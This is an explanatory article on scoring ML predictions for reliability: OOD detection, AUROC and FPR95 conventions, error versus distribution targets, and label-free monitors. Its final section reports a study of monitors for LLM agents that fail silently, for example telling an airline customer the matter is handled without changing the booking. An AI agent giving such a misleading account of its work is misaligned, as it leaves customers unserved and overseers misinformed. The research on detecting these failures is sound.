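# What an out-of-distribution or reliability score must satisfy in deployment: no labels, real-time computation, and a balance of false alarms and misses

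## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A reliability score is a number computed for one input to a machine-learning model, or for one of its predictions, to show how far a user can trust the output. A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned, even when the input looks like nothing in its training data, and it also makes mistakes on inputs that look familiar. The predicted class alone doesn't show whether either problem has occurred. A score with a threshold lets the operator accept some predictions and flag others. Flagging a prediction means withholding it, sending it to a person or replacing it with a safer default.

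For example, a nature reserve might use motion-triggered cameras and a classifier with three classes, deer, boar and fox. For each photograph, the network computes three real numbers called logits, one per class, say 4 for deer, 1 for boar and 0 for fox. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the three exponentials, which gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts deer, the class with the largest probability, and the software uses that probability, 0.936, as the score. The score is above the reserve's threshold of 0.90, so the photograph is added to the deer count without anyone looking at it. The next photograph scores 0.71, which is below the threshold, so it goes to a ranger. The score, the threshold and the action together make up a monitor.

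The 0.936 is the score for one photograph. To measure how well the largest softmax probability picks out bad cases, researchers compute it on a test set where the bad cases are already known and summarize the results in a second kind of number, such as AUROC, defined below. The literature calls both kinds of number "metrics". *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023), a study of ship recognition for an autonomous vessel, lists mutual information, which is computed for each image, as a metric alongside AUROC. "Reliability score" is also ambiguous. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase for a grade given to a whole model, the average of five properties that include accuracy and calibration. Here "score" always means the number for a single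 case, and "evaluation measure" means the figure from the test set.

### What can be different about an input

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, such as another photograph from the same cameras in the same seasons. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual division of OOD inputs into two groups.

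Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. If the reserve installs a new camera with a different lens and a snowy background, a deer in front of it is still a deer, and the classifier may well label it correctly. Corso and colleagues tested models on real shifts like this. One of their datasets holds camera-trap images of 182 species, with no camera shared between the training and test sets. Another holds satellite images for classifying land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward. A third holds tissue slides, with test slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

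Semantic shift brings in classes that the model does not know. If a badger walks past, for example, all three labels the model can choose from are wrong. Li and colleagues describe a cat-and-dog classifier that has to label an airplane.

The correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. For example, when a website changes its rules on acceptable posts, a post that was allowed before can become a violation even though its text is the same.

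Semantic shift comes in degrees. A wolf is near OOD for a model trained on foxes because the two look alike, while a rucksack hung over the lens is far OOD. In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of test for networks of linked documents by choosing which topics to hold out of training. A detector has trouble telling machine learning from theory because they share terminology and citation patterns, but it can tell machine learning from music much more easily. There is no agreed numerical threshold between near and far OOD, and a detector's performance on one is weak evidence of its performance on the other.

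Coverage and selective risk also describe the monitor in operation, and neither refers to distributions. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system accepts the model's prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. If the reserve receives 1,000 photographs and accepts 900, coverage is 90%; if the predicted species is wrong for 27 of those 900, selective risk is 3%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower selective risk if the score tends to rank wrong predictions below right ones. *Average of Pruning* (2023), a paper on making detectors more stable, lists the area under the curve of risk against coverage among its measures for judging scores.

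### Three standard scores

Most of the methods that researchers compare against are post hoc, meaning that they work on a model somebody has already trained and leave its weights alone. Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the logits of a classifier with $K$ classes. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the score from the reserve:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

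The case for MSP rests on Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation that a well-trained network tends to give ID examples a higher MSP than OOD ones. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) builds its method on the same observation. Li and colleagues, who severely criticize the whole approach, nevertheless grant that simple scores such as MSP remain highly competitive even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

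The energy score uses the same logits and skips the division:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so a monitor flags an input when its energy is too high. Dropping the minus sign gives the log-sum-exp, which is high for inputs that look familiar and is often easier to discuss.

The Mahalanobis score goes one step further back in the network, to the features: the vector $e(x)$ of activations in the last layer before the logits. From the training data an engineer computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

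$$s(x) = -\min_c \, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a photograph's features lie 2 units from the deer mean. If the training features have variance 4 in that direction, the squared distance is 4/4 = 1, which is ordinary. If they have variance 0.25, it is 4/0.25 = 16, which is unusual. The term "Mahalanobis distance" also covers other formulas. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses the distance to a single overall mean. That would be a poor choice for the reserve, because the overall mean of deer, boar and fox may lie in an empty region between the three clusters, and an input there would be scored as typical.

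MSP and energy can disagree even though they start from identical numbers. Go back to the photograph with logits (4, 1, 0) and put beside it a second one with logits (10, 7, 6). Every logit has gone up by 6. The gaps between them are unchanged, and the softmax depends only on the gaps, so MSP is about 0.936 both times. The log-sum-exp is about 4.07 for the first photograph and 10.07 for the second. The general relation is

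$$\log \sum_{k} \exp(z_k) = \max_k z_k - \log \mathrm{MSP}(x),$$

so the log-sum-exp contains everything in MSP plus the height of the largest logit. A reserve that demanded a log-sum-exp of at least 6 would accept the second photograph and send the first to the ranger. No threshold on MSP can do this: 0.90 accepts both and 0.95 flags both. The Mahalanobis score might side with either one, since the logits do not determine the features.

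The extra height may carry information about familiarity. Corso and colleagues cite a finding that the largest raw logit beat MSP as a detector, and they attribute this to what the softmax loses when it normalises. That is evidence only for some models on some data, so one has to measure whether it holds for a particular model.

### ROC curves, AUROC and FPR95

If a higher score means more trust, a monitor with a high enough threshold accepts none of the ID or OOD photographs in a test set. As the threshold falls, the monitor accepts a growing share of each. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ID photographs accepted against the share of OOD photographs accepted at each threshold. With a perfect score, the monitor accepts every ID photograph before any OOD one, so the curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top.

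AUROC is the area under this curve. It is more useful to read it as the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD input. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper about faulty test sets for image models, specifies that ties count as half. With three ID photographs scoring 0.98, 0.94 and 0.70 and two OOD photographs scoring 0.94 and 0.60, there are six pairs. The ID photograph wins four and ties one, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

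AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR95 is the false positive rate at one threshold, where the true positive rate is 95%. The evaluator chooses which class to call positive, sets the threshold so that 95% of positives are classified correctly, and reports the share of negatives that are misclassified, so a lower FPR95 is better.

The two measures can rank scores differently. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) compared detectors for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their attributes and links. On Cora, a standard citation network, energy had a slightly better AUROC than MSP (83.09% against 82.55%) but a worse FPR95 (65.21% against 62.39%). Mahalanobis distance was much worse on both (54.74% and 96.30%). On Twitch data, where the OOD cases were social networks from other regions, MSP had an AUROC of 33.59%, which is well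 below chance and means that an unfamiliar case got higher confidence than a familiar one about two times in three. Later sections discuss what each measure hides, but a more immediate problem is that "FPR95" has two meanings.

### Which class is positive?

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a case that it flags but should have accepted, such as an ordinary deer sent to the ranger. A miss is a case that it accepts but should have flagged, such as a badger counted as a boar. Unlike "false positive", these terms mean the same thing whichever class an author calls positive.

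FPR95 measures misses in Liang and colleagues' paper but false alarms in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), because the two papers treat different inputs as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive. Their monitor accepts 95% of ID images, which fixes false alarms at 5%, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that it also accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalies as positive. Their monitor catches 95% of anomalies, which fixes misses at 5%, and FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags.

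Both papers tested MSP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% with one set of OOD images, meaning that about a third of the OOD images were accepted as normal. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% as an average over several sets, but they measure the share of normal images that would have gone to a reviewer. The networks and OOD images also differed, so the similarity is a coincidence, though a reader comparing only the two figures would take them for a replication.

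For example, suppose a test set contains 1,000 ID and 200 OOD photographs, and two monitors each have an advertised FPR95 of 30%.

| Class called positive | Fixed at 5% | Reported as FPR95 | False alarms among 1,000 ID | Misses among 200 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | False alarms | Misses | 50 | 60 |
| Anomalies | Misses | False alarms | 300 | 10 |

With the first monitor, the ranger has little to check, but 60 unknown animals are included in the count. The second monitor catches almost all of them but causes 300 needless checks.

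AUROC stays the same whichever class is called positive, provided that the evaluator also flips the score's sign so that positives should score high. Swapping the classes then reflects the ROC curve in the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which leaves the area unchanged. FPR95 changes because it is read from a different point on the curve. Becktor and colleagues computed it both ways for the same networks. A plain image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 91.09%, with an FPR95 of 51.70% when ID was positive and 30.84% when OOD was. In a network trained with virtual outliers, which are artificial examples placed at the edge of each class, FPR95 fell by more than half to 23.96% with ID positive, but only by about a tenth to 27.71% with OOD positive. The same improvement can therefore look large or small depending on a choice that many papers mention only briefly or leave out.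 On their own ship photographs, FPR95 fell from 54.66% to 32.26% with ID positive, but only from 48.62% to 44.17% with OOD positive.

Becktor and colleagues also complain that earlier papers using the measure cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so. Both versions are still in use. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts ID inputs as positive, while Mittag and colleagues, two years later, count anomalies as positive. The survey also defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples taken for ID, which is a miss rate, but then explains it as the model's propensity for "false alarms". *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) uses its terms consistently, but it counts ID inputs as positive, so its "false negative" is a false alarm and its "false positive" is a miss.

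Some papers treat wrong predictions, instead of OOD inputs, as the cases to flag. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) use the area under the ROC curve as the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. *Average of Pruning* also reports AUROC and FPR95 with misclassified examples as the negatives, so FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor accepts while it accepts 95% of the right ones. A badger labelled "boar" is a miss on either definition. A correctly labelled deer on the new camera should be caught if the monitor is meant to flag OOD inputs, but accepted if it is meant to flag wrong predictions. To interpret an FPR95, a reader therefore needs to know which cases the monitor was meant to flag and which side was held at 95%.

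For a score to be usable in a place like the reserve, seven things have to hold:

1. The score tracks the failure that the operators care about, whether that is an unusual input or a wrong prediction.
2. The software can compute it without knowing the correct answer for the case in hand.
3. The number is ready before the system has to act.
4. Engineers can attach it to the model and the pipeline they already run.
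5. At least one threshold catches enough of the bad cases without discarding too many good predictions.
6. On a continuous stream of data, the alarm comes soon after a real change and seldom without one.
7. The evaluation measure used to choose between scores reflects the thresholds at which the operators can afford to work.

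## Should the score detect unusual inputs or wrong predictions?

A monitor that detects unusual inputs should flag the correctly labelled photo of a deer from the reserve's new, snowy camera, but one that detects wrong predictions should not. An engineer has to choose between these targets before comparing scores, because the target determines which test cases count as misses and which as false alarms. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues defined both targets formally and argued that monitors should aim to detect wrong predictions.

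Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of possible inputs, $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An input outside this set is out of model scope (OMS), and a perfect error monitor flags exactly those inputs. For the OOD target, let $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ be the set of all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A perfect OOD monitor flags exactly the inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$. Only the definition of scope depends on the model $f$. If the reserve trains a different network on the same photographs, the errors worth flagging change but $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ does not.

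MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance can all serve either target. Researchers on both sides build monitors in much the same way, from the training data and usually the model's own features, and differ in how they label the test cases. The reserve can meet four kinds of case:

| Input | Prediction | Example | OOD target | Error target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Right | An ordinary deer labelled "deer" | Accept | Accept |
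| ID | Wrong | A young boar on a familiar camera labelled "fox" | Accept | Flag |
| OOD | Right | A deer on the snowy camera labelled "deer" | Flag | Accept |
| OOD | Wrong | A badger labelled "boar" | Flag | Flag |

A perfect OOD monitor would accept the young boar that the model counts as a fox, and it would waste the ranger's time by flagging the snowy deer. Researchers who restrict OOD to semantic shift avoid the second problem, because deer is a training label. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), for instance, defines the quantity to estimate as $P(y \notin \mathbb{Y}_{\mathrm{in}} \mid x)$, the probability that the true label $y$ lies outside the set of training labels, and gives 1 − MSP as a baseline estimate. Under that definition a model is never right about an OOD input, but a perfect monitor would still accept the mislabelled boar.

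The boundary of $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is also hard to draw. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the images look different but the network still classifies four in five correctly, so it is unclear whether a detector should reject them. An agreed accuracy threshold could define a whole set of images as OOD, but it would not determine whether a single image is OOD. The error target requires only a correct label for each test case, not a boundary of this kind.

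### What a perfect OOD detector lets through

To measure how much the targets differ, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs of SVHN) with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three were the ID test images after brightening, blurring or pixelating, and three were adversarial, meaning an algorithm had slightly altered the test images to cause errors. This gave 27 OOD datasets, which became 54 scenarios with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet.

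In their first experiment, they simulated a detector that flags every OOD image and accepts every ID one, which was possible because they knew which images were OOD. They then counted how many of the model's errors it caught. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median share caught was below 93%, and the errors it missed were all on ID images. With altered or adversarial images, the detector caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct predictions, which could not happen with new classes because the model is always wrong about them.

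The 7% depends heavily on the mix of test cases. Suppose the reserve's classifier mislabels 5% of known animals. On a test set of 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown animals, it makes 1,050 errors, 50 on known animals and 1,000 on unknown ones. A perfect OOD detector catches the 1,000, or 95% of the errors. In a week with 980 known animals and 20 unknown ones, the classifier makes 69 errors, 49 on known animals and 20 on unknown ones, and the same detector catches only 29%. Where new classes are rare, most errors come from familiar inputs, so a benchmark with a large OOD set overstates how well OOD detection works as a safeguard.

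Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance, MSP with ReAct, energy with ReAct, and Outside-the-Box. They used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to check whether one monitor in each pair was consistently better over the 54 scenarios, once with OOD labels and once with error labels. ReAct clips the largest activations in the last layer, and its benefit was clearest on errors. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that hold the features of the training images and flags whatever falls outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but not of OOD inputs. The tests don't measure how large these differences are, and they use the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, which an operator without labels could not find. Still, an engineer who picks a monitor for its OOD results can't assume it is also the best at catching errors.

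Other comparisons reached similar conclusions. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested scores against many causes of failure and found the plain softmax baseline best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets. None consistently beat softmax, and scores that were better at OOD detection were not necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar data. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), citing several studies, still describes methods tuned for OOD detection as generally worse at detecting failures.

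The choice of target also affects how to fit a monitor. People usually fit it on every training image, treating each as normal data. But the ResNet that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those tend to have unusual features, so a box drawn around the features of all the images becomes much larger. Including them is correct for an OOD monitor, since they come from the training distribution, but it makes little sense to teach an error monitor that they are safe. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple Outside-the-Box monitor both ways. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the mean share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77 (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). The share of flagged cases that were errors stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, though the test also detected a small, consistent decrease. The gain is modest and was shown for only one type of monitor, but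 the change is easy to try.

### Can a classifier's features reveal an unfamiliar input?

The simulation assumes a perfect OOD detector and asks what it would be worth. Li and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog classifier appeared earlier, doubt that anyone can build even a good one out of an ordinary classifier. Their argument runs like this:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its own classes. It gives no reward for features that would separate those classes from everything else.
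2. A post hoc score uses only these features, or the logits that the network computes from them.
3. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, the score cannot tell them apart.
4. If their features do differ, the useful differences depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, which the engineer does not know in advance.
5. Logits express doubt about which known label fits. An input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar, and unfamiliar without being ambiguous.

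They conclude that a better formula cannot remove the problem, because features and logits measure something other than whether an input came from another distribution.

In the clearest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

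An experiment with only three classes is easy to criticize, so Li and colleagues repeated it with four networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which no deployed monitor has. The oracle still could not cleanly separate new examples on hard sets such as ImageNet-OOD, whose images show new classes close to those in the training data. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC stayed more than 5 percentage points below 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible, but strictly that applies to a linear classifier. A more flexible one might recover some of it from the same features.

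Much of the remaining error came from not knowing which directions in feature space to use. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best exposed a given OOD set, Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures, or the plants and animals of iNaturalist. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) gives some independent evidence that the training task matters. It built eight uncertainty methods on four classifiers, each trained for a different task on fetal ultrasound images. On one set of scans with unfamiliar anatomy, a classifier trained to recognize the scanner did slightly better than the others.

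Logit-based scores fail in both of the predicted ways. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, any of which could be the right label. Networks are unsure about these photographs even though they come from the training distribution, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, produced confidence similar to that of ID images, and the scores did no better than chance. Over 14 models, the average FPR95 of the logit-based scores was above 60%, meaning that monitors set to accept 95% of ID images also accepted most of the OOD images.

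Common remedies do not fix the mismatch. One adds an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Bayesian methods, another remedy, measure the uncertainty about the network's weights that comes from limited data. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but the number of unfamiliar inputs does not. In Li and colleagues' experiment, detection got worse with more training data.

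*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, offers a partial reply. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, when memos were the "OOD" class. The test was flawed because memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's examples of normal data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, AUROC rose to 0.911. Some apparent failures of OOD detection are therefore failures of the benchmark, and a result well below 0.5 is a reason to check for this error first. The corrected tests still show a gap of the kind that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. The information was mostly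 present in these data, but it was hard to find without OOD examples.

Much of this argument does not count against a score meant only to predict errors. Such a score should measure something close to doubt about which known label fits. Flagging a photograph of a deer and a boar is a false alarm for an OOD monitor, but an error monitor could reasonably send it to a ranger if the software can record only one species. Engineers also design image networks so that the prediction for a deer stays the same when the background changes, and Li and colleagues note that this works directly against using those predictions to detect covariate shift. For an error monitor, this insensitivity is an advantage, because a snowy background does not matter if the label is still right.

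Changing the target from unusual inputs to wrong predictions does not solve the problem of identical features, however. If a dog has the same features as a cat, the network gives both the same label and any post hoc score gives both the same number. "Cat" is right for one and wrong for the other, so the score cannot separate the error from the correct prediction. The same problem occurs between familiar classes when two animals with different labels have the same features. Using errors as the target answers the objection that MSP cannot recognize a new camera, but MSP still cannot detect an animal that the network cannot distinguish from a boar.

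### Reasons to keep OOD as a target

If errors are what matter, OOD detection might seem useful only as a way to find them. It is at least an exact way for new classes, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong. The reserve's classifier, for example, mislabels every badger, whatever its network and weights. An engineer can therefore collect photographs of badgers, wolves and rucksacks once and use them to test every future model without relabeling anything.

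For some inputs the error target has no clear answer. The definition of model scope uses the correct label, $\Omega(x)$, but a photograph may be so dark or corrupted that nobody can supply one. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one heavily brightened CIFAR-10 image still shows a dog. They present this as a difficulty for the definition of OOD, but it is equally a difficulty for deciding whether the prediction was right. A monitor that flags the image because it is far too bright does not need the correct label.

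A classifier can also be right by luck. Suppose the reserve's cameras produce 300 nearly black photographs, 100 each of deer, boar and fox, and the classifier labels all of them "deer". It is right 100 times. By the definition of scope, those 100 photographs are safe, so a monitor that flags the whole batch raises 100 false alarms. Few rangers would consider those alarms false. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) redefines "out of model scope" to exclude such cases. An input is in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which the final prediction has been shown to rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if it is confident or happens to be correct.

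This is a good objection to labelling cases one at a time, but a weaker objection to using errors as the target. A score that estimates the probability of error would give each black photograph about a two-in-three chance of being misclassified, and any sensible threshold would flag them all. The 100 false alarms appear only when the evaluator judges each case by how it turned out. The redefinition also has a drawback, since it depends on someone having identified the right internal features, and a network might use others that work perfectly well.

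Guérin and some of his co-authors have since become more accepting of OOD detection. Their later paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), keeps it as a separate task but restricts it to monitors that examine only the input. It classifies scores based on a model's features or logits, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, as out-of-model-scope monitoring, because an unusual feature vector may come from an unusual input or from the model processing the input incorrectly. By this classification, most of what the literature calls OOD detection is error detection evaluated with the wrong labels.

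They tried the division on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The OOD monitor compared four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) with their usual range in the training data. The error monitor drew boxes around the network's outputs for correct training detections. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The OOD monitor caught errors on 4.1% of all images and the error monitor on 4.0%, but the OOD monitor also rejected good predictions on 15.0% of images, compared with 6.6% for the error monitor. Together they caught errors on 7.1% of images, close to the sum of their separate rates, so they were largely finding different errors.

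The results were different on artificially damaged images. With the mildest level of random noise, the network failed on 31.9% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these failures, while the error monitor caught only about one in eight. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6%, and the error monitor caught about one in seventeen. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the model's internals is affected by the same disturbance as the model, which is a strong reason to have at least one check that does not pass through the network. But the OOD monitor caught every failure under the mildest noise by rejecting practically every image, including the two-thirds that the network had read correctly, which amounts to switching the vision system off. With a medium level of frosted blur, each monitor caught fewer than a sixth of the failures.

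A check on the input alone also avoids the problem Li and colleagues describe, because it does not use the classifier's features, but it is crude. A badger at dusk is about as bright as a boar at dusk, so measuring brightness or saturation will not show that the reserve has a new species. Dario and colleagues accept that detecting semantic shift requires a method that can interpret the content of the image. This means adding a second model, whose own features will also miss some shifts.

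### Grading errors by where they come from

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao offer a compromise that keeps errors as the target but still takes distributions into account. A test case gets the label +1 if the deployed classifier is right and −1 if it is wrong, so inputs from new classes are always −1. This matches the definition of model scope, but Averly and Chao report results separately for ordinary ID inputs, inputs under covariate shift and new classes. That way, good results on many easy badgers cannot hide a monitor's failure on boars that the classifier mislabels.

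Their results show why covariate shift needs labels that depend on the model. They tested classifiers on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar ImageNet classes in other styles, and set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. Two of the three models below are CLIP models, which were pretrained on very diverse images. The last column subtracts the second column from the third to give the smallest share of ImageNet-R images that could be both accepted and wrong.

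| Model | Correctly classified | Accepted | Accepted and wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 35.4% |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 60.6% | 92.3% | 31.7% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% | 8.4% |

The monitor on CLIP-ViT-L/14 is the worst of the three at detecting covariate shift, since it flags fewer than 4% of the shifted images. It may well be the best for an operator who wants correct labels, because most of the predictions it accepts are right. If a reserve ranked monitors by how well they detected images from a new camera, it would penalize the classifier for labeling those images correctly.

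Averly and Chao compared five scores on several networks, using four datasets with covariate shift and eight with new classes. MSP was the best at separating right from wrong predictions on ordinary images for every network, and generally the best under covariate shift. No score was consistently best on new classes. MSP tended to do worse than other scores there on the more accurate networks, but it was the best for CLIP-ResNet50. Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate networks, but one ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many of the others and its errors were harder to detect. Replacing a model with a more accurate one can therefore make the monitor less effective.

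Their labels also change the threshold. The usual rule is to accept 95% of all ID test images, including misclassified ones. Averly and Chao accept 95% of the correctly classified ones. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so leaving them out allows a higher threshold, which made all five scores let through fewer inputs from new classes. MSP improved the most. The monitor also rejects more ID images, but most of the extra ones are misclassified.

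A single score still has to cover both an unknown badger and a mislabelled boar, and a change that helps with one can hurt with the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which mixes patches of different training images. The CutMix network was better at telling CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits but worse at separating its wrong predictions from its correct ones. They propose scoring separately whether the input is familiar and whether the label is right, and accepting a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. With the best thresholds, this does at least as well as either score alone, because either threshold can be set to accept everything. Finding those thresholds, however, takes labelled examples of both kinds of failure. In their experiments, adding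 the OOD score helped a lot with far OOD inputs and very little with near ones. At the reserve, the two scores would probably catch a rucksack covering the lens but might still let a badger be counted as a boar.

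## What "without labels" means and what it rules out

A photograph whose species somebody already knows does not need a classifier, so the reserve's monitor has to work without the correct answer for the case in hand. Papers call such monitors "label-free", but some use the word for stronger claims about how the monitor was built or how anyone knows that it works. A monitor can be:

- **label-free to compute**, if the software can score a live input without its correct answer;
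- **label-free to fit**, if nobody used labelled failures to fit the score or set the threshold;
- **label-free to check**, if the operators can tell how well the monitor or the model is doing without labelling any live cases.

| Score | To compute | To fit | To check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy | Yes | Yes, if the threshold comes from ordinary inputs | No |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes, but it needs the class labels of the training data | No |
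| Supervised probe | Yes | No | No |

The three standard scores need only the network's activations or logits for the live input. MSP and energy require no fitting beyond the trained classifier, and an engineer can set the threshold at the value that 95% of familiar photographs exceed. Mahalanobis distance uses labels to compute the means for deer, boar and fox, but those labels describe normal data. Setting Averly and Chao's threshold, which accepts 95% of correctly classified images, also requires knowing which validation predictions were wrong. A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell failures from successes by their activations. Once trained, it needs no labels, so its developers could call it label-free in the weakest sense.

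Checking any of these scores requires labels. The reserve can read its coverage from the software's log, but someone has to label photographs to measure the selective risk, AUROC or FPR95.

### Does picking out the successes use a label?

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) formally defines "label-free to fit" for AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. The paper studies agents that serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. These agents can fail silently, for example by handing the customer over to a colleague with a polite message without changing the booking.

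The monitor starts from a set $\mathcal{B}$ of trusted runs, which are runs that succeeded. At step $t$ of a new run it reads the model's activations $h_t$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and measures their distance from the mean $\mu$ of the trusted runs in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

The run's score is its largest $z_t$, so a high score is a bad sign here. The monitor can also add other signals, such as how far the text of the run is from trusted text. If $D$ is the final score, the definition requires that

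$$\theta = \hat{E}(\mathcal{B}), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{thr}} = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{D(b) : b \in \mathcal{B}\}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is everything the procedure $\hat{E}$ fits, such as $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the threshold is the value that 90% of the trusted runs stay below. Neither expression may use failure labels. This allows adding the signals with equal weights but rules out choosing the weights that give the best AUROC on labelled failures.

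Selecting $\mathcal{B}$ does use a label, however, because each admitted run must be known to have succeeded, and success is one of the label's two values. The definition doesn't count this because it starts after the selection. In the main experiment, 64 of 660 runs succeeded, and Naagarajan and Streif know which ones because the benchmark checks the final state of a database. The same check identifies the 596 failures, but the monitor does not use them, so "free of labelled failures" would be a more accurate name.

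This is still a useful property, because evidence of success can be easier to get than evidence of failure. For example, a passenger boarding the rebooked flight confirms that the run worked, but a customer's silence doesn't show whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif assume that a deployment can recognize successes from later outcomes like this. They also tested the effect of mistakes by adding failures to the trusted set in a smaller collection of 165 runs, until about 30% of the set was contaminated. The AUROC of the activation score changed only from 0.842 to 0.849, while that of a text-based score fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failing run look normal, so the failures barely change an average over steps. This doesn't show that the selection is unnecessary, because 87% of the runs in that collection failed, and a trusted set chosen without outcome information would have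 been mostly failures.

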